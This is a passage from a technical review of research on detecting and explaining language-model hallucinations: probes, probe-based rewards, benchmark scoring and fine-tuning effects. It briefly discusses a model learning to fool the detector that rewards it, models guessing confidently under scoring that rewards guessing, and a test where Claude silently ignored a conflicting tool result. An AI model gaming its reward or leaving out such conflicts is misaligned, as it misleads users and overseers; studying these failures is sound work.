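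| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the detector | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The detector removed 83 percent of the wrong answers but also 55 percent of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

### Probes as rewards in training

A detector can also help to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct its own long answers. The team, from Goodfire, built the training in four steps:

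1. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If this probability reaches 0.7, a separate prompt tells the model that the claim may be wrong and asks it to keep, correct or withdraw it.
3. Two more probes score the result, one for corrections and one for withdrawals.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A withdrawal can earn at most about two-thirds as much as a correction, which favours correcting a claim where the model can.

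In one answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019. The model then withdrew the claim and advised the reader to check the source.

The main result is a 58 percent drop in hallucinations. The averages below, from three runs, show where the drop came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the false claims using web search.

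| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no corrections added | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted while it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after allowing for what the corrections did | 7.4 |

Training alone reduced false claims by only 10 percent. The largest reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the text. It also made slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 64. In the last step, the corrections resolved 3.1 false claims per answer but altered 0.9 true ones. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent in the original model, so more than half of the total reduction needed no training. For each false claim resolved, the trained model used the best of 32 attempts, as chosen by the probes.

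Training a model against a detector can teach it to fool the detector rather than to improve. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't change. The trained model could still have found wording that misled the probes, but Gemini's independent searches confirmed that its corrections had improved. The probes also selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made as many claims as before training, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

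These checks share a weakness, because Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would not show it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Training made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. The original model kept them 29 to 44 percent of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Keeping a flagged claim earned no reward, so the model learned to correct or withdraw whatever the probe flagged. In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction derailed the rest of the text. For example, one answer about a real Supreme Court case went on to deny that the case existed.

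This makes the base rate especially important. About 16 percent of the claims in these answers were false. The probe caught 56 percent of those, and 85 percent of its flags were right. The published counts imply a false positive rate of roughly 2 percent. If only 5 percent of claims were false, and the probe's catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same, it would catch 28 false claims in every 1,000 claims and flag about 17 true ones. The trained model resolves about 58 percent of the false claims that the probe catches, or 16 of the 28. The corrections would then spoil about as many claims as they repaired, and any benefit would have to come from the model writing more carefully afterwards.

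### What detection costs

A linear probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds one short calculation per token. Semantic entropy requires ten extra continuations per claim, or 640 for an answer with 64 claims, plus up to 45 comparisons per claim to group the continuations by meaning. Searching the web for every entity in an answer cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70 and took 45 seconds.

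The difference in cost matters most in training, which needs millions of judgements. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that search fees alone would have cost $344,000 if Gemini had graded the same attempts.

This roughly 90-fold saving leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and withdrawals. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, those labels would have cost roughly $60,000. Including that cost brings the saving on a single training run closer to fivefold. The saving grows if others can reuse the labels, as Obeso and colleagues' results suggest they can. Their probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

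## What the detectors respond to

A probe that predicts wrong answers could be responding to truth, to recall or to surface cues. If it responds to truth, it should catch errors of every kind. If it responds to whether the model is recalling something about the subject, it should miss errors in which the model recalls a false association. If it responds to surface cues in the text, such as an obscure name or a type of question that models often get wrong, it should do no better than a detector given only the text, and rewording the question might make it fail.

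### Errors that come from recall

Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. A model that has learned this association may correctly say that he began his political career there, but it may also say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, because it draws on something the model has learned about the subject. If a model has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination. Unassociated hallucinations are typical confabulations, but associated ones are harder to classify, because the model has learned a link between Obama and Chicago but not that he was born there.

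To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q is the set after blocking and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and log 2, or about 0.69, if the two predictions have no answers in common. Here is an example with invented probabilities for three cities:

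| Subject | Attention to subject | Chicago | Honolulu | Portland | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | open | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| | blocked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Brenda Johnston | open | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | |
| | blocked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

An error counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers. The tests used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated.

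Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate right answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

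Mistral 7B gave similar results. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed also detected unassociated errors better than associated ones, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.62.

The vectors at the last token suggest why. By layer 25 of Llama, the vectors for right answers differed greatly from one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, because each had received information about its own subject. The vectors for associated errors were just as spread out and overlapped with those for right answers. The vectors for unassociated errors were more alike, with an average similarity of about 0.5, probably because the wording they shared influenced them more than their subjects did.

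Training a model to refuse had the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then refused 82 percent of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors. This was about the same rate at which it refused questions it had previously answered correctly, 29.5 percent. When the training used associated errors instead, the model refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

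### How far the labels build in the result

The labels sort errors by how much they depend on the subject, so a probe that measures this dependence can easily separate unassociated errors from right answers but will have difficulty with associated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for attention. As independent checks, they corrupted the vectors at the subject and at the last token, and found that both changes affected right answers and associated errors more than unassociated errors. The check at the subject isn't very independent, because those vectors can affect the answer only through attention.

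The poor results for associated errors are stronger evidence against the idea that these vectors mainly represent truth. The labelling would not prevent a truth signal from separating a false birthplace from a true one when both depend equally on the subject, but the best probe found only a weak signal of this kind, with an AUROC of 0.69.

Some associated errors may not come from a stored association. Blocking attention to a name hides the name's form as well as anything the model has stored about the person. If a model guesses a Spanish name for the father of someone with a Spanish surname, the test may count the guess as associated even though the model has stored nothing about the family.

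Associated errors made up 16 percent of Llama's errors overall, but they were more common for famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 1 percent of answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 14 and 34 percent, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all errors. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector will miss more errors in practice than its average score suggests.

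*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) also describes errors that signals of uncertainty would miss. It shows that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. These errors were consistent across models and datasets, and existing methods had limited success in reducing them. But they were distinctive enough to single out, so a detector designed for them may be possible.

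On some tasks, most of a model's mistakes can be errors it makes despite knowing the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, then asked separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong one and the fact that fitted the right one. One configuration of Claude answered both correctly in 76 percent of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. These wrong choices accounted for 61 percent of its errors. A probe that only checks whether a model has recalled relevant facts could easily miss such errors, because the failure lies in how the model uses the facts.

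### Signals from the question and from the answer

Cheang and colleagues' probes read the prompt before the model answers. A probe that reads the answer's tokens has more information available. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested where such probes get their information, using 12 models and four sets of questions.

Researchers trained a probe to detect wrong answers, then blocked attention to the question's key tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking attention to random question tokens had little effect.

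Two further experiments supported the distinction:

- When the researchers replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with one from another question, making the answer wrong, the probe changed its verdict much more often in question-anchored cases.
- When they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer to read, the probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

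Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects, and the models answered them more accurately. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal comes from the link between question and answer when a model has learned the fact, and from the answer alone when it hasn't.

The way the answers are grouped may partly create this pattern. If blocking the question makes the probe classify most answers as wrong, only the answers it had previously classified as right could change classification. The question-anchored group would then contain more right answers, whatever the underlying mechanism.

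The answer-anchored signal also can't directly measure truth when the answer is short, because an answer like "Columbia" is neither true nor false without a question. A probe that gives the same result without the question must be using something that tends to accompany errors, such as an unusual name or a vague phrase. Longer answers can contain claims that a model could check against what it has stored.

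Separating the two signals improved detection. Luo and colleagues used a second probe to predict the kind of case, then adjusted the attention from the answer to the question accordingly. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. They call the model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of case "self-awareness". Popularity also differs between the two groups, so a simpler explanation is that the second probe detects popular subjects.

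These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, since both studies find a signal that depends on how the model processes the subject and link it to stored knowledge. Luo and colleagues didn't test associated errors separately, so their better scores don't show that reading the answer would reveal that "Chicago" is a false birthplace.

### What the text alone can predict

A detector may need less access to the model than its developers assume. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia page views alone separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93.

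Datasets can also reveal the right answer by accident. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of them put the answers to be judged into the prompt, often a correct one and an invented one together. The invented answers may differ from the correct ones in style or length, so a probe can learn to recognise those differences instead of the error.

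To test whether detectors could rely on wording alone, one study built a control that compares only the words in the correct and invented answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most widely used datasets. The study's own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers itself. This drop is more convincing evidence of reliance on wording than the control's score, because the control uses the correct answer, which a real detector would not have.

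Results differed greatly between the two datasets that contain freely written answers. On HaluBench, the researchers' own probe and a 2023 method by Azaria and Mitchell both reached 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B, while most methods that learn without labelled errors did much worse. On RAGTruth, where an error is a claim that the supplied documents don't support, the researchers report that all methods were close to chance.

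Some of the published figures conflict with this summary. In the full results, one method scores 0.78 on RAGTruth, and the text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench, where it should have been near chance. HaluBench may therefore contain surface cues too.

The criticism applies to only some of the evidence for probes. Orgad et al. and Obeso et al. tested probes on answers the models wrote themselves, so their results don't depend on planted answers. Their probes could still have used other surface cues, such as the topic of a question.

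Detectors can fail when questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest models almost perfectly on the original questions, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of new questions. The dishonest models had been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded true and false statements without changing their meaning, and concluded that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the training text.

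Surface cues don't fully explain the detectors' accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. It used the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple surface features and 0.64 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt and response. The probe did not clearly beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text, which also did better than the word-based classifier. But the hidden states still carried a signal when the study compared two answers to the same question, so the signal can't come only from how hard the question is.

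### Reading one model's errors with another model

Two studies from October 2026 find that probes can work well on activations from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. This would be unexpected if the probes detected something private to the answering model.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an "observer" model read the documents, question and finished answer from RAGTruth without generating any text. They averaged the observer's activations at one middle layer over the answer's tokens, then used a linear probe to predict whether the answer contained an unsupported claim. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 across four observers. The answers came from six other models, including GPT-4, whose activations are not available to outside researchers.

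This also shows that activation probes can work on RAGTruth, although the *PARALLAX* results had suggested otherwise. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers and limited each vector to 512 dimensions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only 500 answers and trained on 400 of them, and their probe for Llama 3.3 70B used 49,164 numbers per answer. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can easily memorise the training set.

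The score of 0.89 is partly inflated. The six models' error rates ranged from 9 to 56 percent, so a detector can raise its score by recognising the style of an error-prone model. When the researchers scored each model's answers separately, the best observer's average AUROC was 0.86. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02, so the probe doesn't need to be trained on a model's writing beforehand.

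Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which an unsupported claim begins. They compared detectors that read Mistral 7B's own activations with detectors that read those of SmolLM2, a model a quarter of its size, as it processed Mistral's text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events and would be 0.005 for random guessing here. With the best type of detector, SmolLM2's activations gave a score of 0.242 and Mistral's gave 0.221. But the test contained only 57 tokens that began an unsupported claim, and two of the five types of detector did better with Mistral's activations. The result shows that a smaller observer can be competitive, but the test was too small to show that it is better.

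In RAGTruth, models write their answers from supplied documents, so an observer can compare an answer with the documents, whichever model wrote it. When a model answers from its weights, the observer has no documents to compare, although it might know the fact. Gupta and Buscaldi also tested SmolLM2's answers to questions from PsiloQA, a dataset in which models answer without documents. On the same measure, a detector that read Gemma 2 2B scored 0.47, while those that read SmolLM2's own activations scored at most 0.38. Gemma is the more capable model, so it may know more of the facts. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on other models' long factual answers, so observers aren't limited to checking documents.

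### Whether a model knows that it is inventing

A successful probe on a model's own activations shows that they contain information related to errors, but any capable reader of the same text might have similar information. The probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that a model can detect when it is inventing an answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which trains one probe on the answering model's activations and another on those of a different model reading the same question. The answering model would count as having privileged knowledge, such as whether its retrieval succeeded, only if the probe on its own activations performed better.

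Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence for private information of this kind. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned on certain subjects, their probe's scores for those subjects rose. The input names were the same as before, so the probe must have detected a change in the model.

A model may not be able to use even private information when it answers. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their observer models directly whether an answer contained an unsupported claim. The models' responses had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73, far below the scores of probes on the same models. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Obeso and colleagues found a similar gap for long answers.

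The claim is most plausible for unassociated errors. Models process unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones, and this difference can affect whether they refuse to answer. For associated errors, the evidence suggests that models have little internal sign of the error. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may be in much the same state as when it correctly recalls someone else's birthplace.

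### Steering that fails to correct errors

If the signal a probe detects helps cause errors, changing it should change how often a model is right. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 TriviaQA questions and calculated the vector difference between its average activations for wrong and right answers. They then added this vector to the residual stream just before the model began its answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

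None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected a wrong answer. Steering at the last layer instead of the best layer for detection gave the same result. The probes were also modest detectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the probability of the answer alone. The probes covered only the first few positions of the response, so they may have missed the stronger signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the exact answer tokens.

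Roy and colleagues report a correction rate of exactly zero, which is surprisingly low. Qwen gave about 180 wrong answers, and sampling at random instead of always taking the likeliest token should turn a few of them into right ones even without steering. But the rate was still zero with sampling. The researchers report no check that steering changed the models' answers at all, so the intervention may have been too weak or the scoring too strict.

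Another, more basic reason to expect failure is that the same direction is added for every question, so it can't contain the fact each answer needs. Pushing a model towards the state typical of right answers might make it more confident, but it can't supply "Honolulu" for one question and "Hamburg" for another. At best, it could help the model use an answer it has already partly retrieved. The test is therefore better evidence that adding the direction won't fix errors in general than that the signal has no causal role.

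Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026). They trained probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and obtained AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. They then changed the neurons that best predicted errors, as well as two broader directions in the activations, and compared the effects with those of changing random neurons and unrelated directions.

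Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference could be due to chance. Stronger interventions didn't make right answers more likely, and none of the 16 comparisons across models and datasets was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to detect a modest effect.

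The probes' scores may overstate how well they detected errors, because the researchers combined four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, for instance, got 74 percent wrong in a set of medical licensing questions but only 5 percent in a set generated automatically from research papers. A detector that only recognised the dataset would do well on the combined questions, and we can calculate how well from the published counts.

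| Model | Probe, all datasets | Knowing only the dataset | Probe, licensing questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising the dataset would explain almost the whole score. It could also explain why probes on 500 random neurons did about as well as probes on the best neurons, since many neurons probably respond to a question's format. Changing neurons that identify a format would probably not correct medical errors. Llama's probe also worked well within single datasets, so its failure to provide control is more informative.

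Both studies steered one layer at a time. Vankadaru and colleagues note that changing several layers, or a whole circuit, might still work. Activations can correct an answer when they carry information about the particular question, as they did when Ruscio and Thompson copied the residual stream from a successful prompt into a failing one.

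## How much of real hallucination this explains

Most of the evidence on recall comes from open models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. In these studies, the models usually complete a short prompt that names one subject and one relation, and researchers often check only the first token of the answer. People mostly use much larger models, which write long answers, cite sources, reason before they answer and search the web.

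Even if the error rate per claim stays the same, a longer answer is more likely to contain an error. In Goodfire's experiments with Gemma 3 12B, the original model's answers contained about 64 claims each. If each claim had an independent 1 percent chance of being false, about 47 percent of such answers (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) would contain at least one false claim.

An invented citation also combines several facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave a wrong title and year. DeepSeek-R1 placed the dissertation at Harvard, Llama 4 Scout placed it at MIT, and each invented a different title. Studies that check only the first token can't show how a model composes the rest of a false title.

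Reasoning and search tools can both prevent errors, but the model still has to choose between guessing and declining when a search finds nothing.

### Current error and abstention rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company, which evaluates AI models, publishes three figures for each model:

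- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer.
- The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

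If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can estimate how two of these models responded.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

A hallucination rate of 69 percent therefore doesn't mean that 69 percent of Fable 5.1's answers are false. It means that when the model doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. The share of all questions answered wrongly is a product of two factors:

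wrong answers = questions without a right answer × hallucination rate

The rate of false answers is 0.32 × 0.69 = 0.22 for Fable 5.1 and 0.41 × 0.11 = 0.05 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini gives fewer right answers, so its lower rate comes from declining much more often, not from better recall. The two factors aren't fully separate, since a model that declines a question might have been able to answer it correctly.

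Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved more than their scores have.

A model can still gain accuracy by guessing more. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy but only 15th at avoiding hallucinations. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

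Other tests define hallucination rates differently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1 percent of all questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2 percent. If it answered the rest correctly, its hallucination rate would be 18 percent by Artificial Analysis' definition, and 27 percent of its attempted answers would be wrong.

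These figures don't measure how often models make false statements in everyday use, because the tests consist of deliberately hard questions. The figures are more useful for comparing how models behave when they don't know something.

### Why learning to predict text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to how developers train and test models. Their first argument, about pretraining, links producing an answer to the apparently easier task of judging whether an answer is valid.

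Suppose a question has V valid answers and E plausible wrong ones. We build a test in which half the items are valid answers, as common as they are in the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count an answer as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of generated answers that are wrong ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

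Here δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and their share of the training text. The proof deals with the two kinds of misjudgement separately:

1. Each wrong answer that the model accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
2. The valid answers that the model rejects make up half as much of the test as of the training text. A calibrated model gives the rejected answers as much probability, in total, as the training text does. At most V/E of this can go to valid answers, because each gets 1/E or less, so the rest goes to wrong ones.

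A birthday that the training text never mentions shows how tight the bound can be. The model can do no better than to give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones, the threshold is 1/364, so every date falls below it and is rejected. The model therefore misclassifies all the valid items, which are half the test, for an error rate of 0.5, and δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, and the actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 percent.

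Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a poorly calibrated model could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text badly. The result therefore applies to base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a chatbot.

Facts that appear only once in the training text help to estimate the minimum error rate. If a text mentions birthdays ten times, with five mentions for Einstein, three for another person and one each for two others, then 20 percent of the mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate how often the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone new. A calibrated base model that has to guess these birthdays will get about 20 percent of such questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of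 this result, without prompts or the option to decline, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The single mentions are only a statistical proxy for people the model has never read about, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model forgets a fact it has seen once.

### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

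Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0. Even a random birthday, with p = 1/365, is worth trying. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes

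p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

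The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, Gemini leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3 on the same answers, Gemini would lead by about 45 to 2. Either model might answer differently if it knew the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions.

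The calculation shows which strategy scores best, but not how strongly benchmarks influence how developers train models. In the recent Claude results, accuracy and wrong answers rose together, which fits the argument, but other changes in training could have had the same effect.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Training can also damage recall of facts that a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

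The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple formula explained 86 percent of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the training set are known and half are unknown, the formula predicts 40.6 percent accuracy when the model has learned only the known facts, and 36.4 percent when it has learned the unknown ones too.

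The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was still 95.6 percent when training stopped at the best point, but 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) connected this effect to the recall process in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and birth year. When all the training facts for one attribute were new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had already learned about, and accuracy on real facts from Wikidata also fell.

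The fine-tuned model also attended less to the person's name just before it produced the attribute, which is when a model normally extracts that attribute. Adding a small number of known facts at the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy. One plausible explanation is that a name doesn't help predict the answer when the model has stored nothing about it, so training teaches the model to rely on the other words in the question. But attention and accuracy changed together, which doesn't prove that weaker attention caused the errors.

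### Where the two accounts differ

Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-token prediction. It can explain why some errors are unavoidable in a base model and why a chatbot might learn to guess, but not why a model says Angela Merkel was born in Berlin. Circuit studies can trace that error through the network, but they don't explain why developers end up with a model that answers when it doesn't know. Incentives to guess might affect, for example, the circuit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer by default.

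In the theorem about facts seen once, errors arise because the training text never supplied the answer. But Calderon and colleagues traced most of the strongest models' errors to failed recall, even for obscure subjects. The theorem allows for such errors because it sets only a minimum error rate, but it doesn't predict them. Declining to answer is sensible when a model lacks the fact, but not when the model could retrieve it by reasoning.

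Better scoring also helps only if a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate suggests that models often have a usable signal. But internal signals only weakly separate right answers from associated hallucinations, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, so penalizing wrong answers would probably do little to prevent them.

### Errors in reading and counting

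Some errors don't involve a missing or unrecalled fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Models can also misread data in the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, asked Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films and supplied about 20 facts with each, in the form "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The supplied facts included the answer, but the model still made mistakes. The researchers compared right and wrong answers on two measures:

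- Attention concentration is the attention that the answer's tokens pay to the facts linking the question to the right answer, minus the attention they pay to everything else.
- Alignment is how closely the hidden states behind the answer resemble the model's own encoding of the supplied facts.

Wrong answers had slightly more concentrated attention and lower alignment on average. When attention was spread widely, 5 percent of answers were wrong if alignment was high, compared with 22 percent if it was low. Li and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers fail to use the supplied facts and rely instead on what the model has stored.

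The evidence for this mechanism is weak. Alignment correlated at only 0.15 with whether the answer was right, and attention concentration at −0.05. No experiment changed either one to see whether the answers changed, and low alignment doesn't show that the model used a stored fact instead. On questions about tables, 81 to 88 percent of answers were wrong regardless of the two measures' values.

A detector that combined the measures had an AUROC of 0.83, but attention concentration and alignment are both defined using the right answer, so no one could calculate them without already knowing it. The study provides better evidence that supplying the facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer than it does about what causes wrong answers.

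### Evidence from production models

In its July 2026 system card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These are failures to express uncertainty, which we would expect from the incentive-based account.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a large commercial model more closely by translating its activations into text. The researchers trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

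In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since features for the model's own answer had more influence than those for the tool's output.

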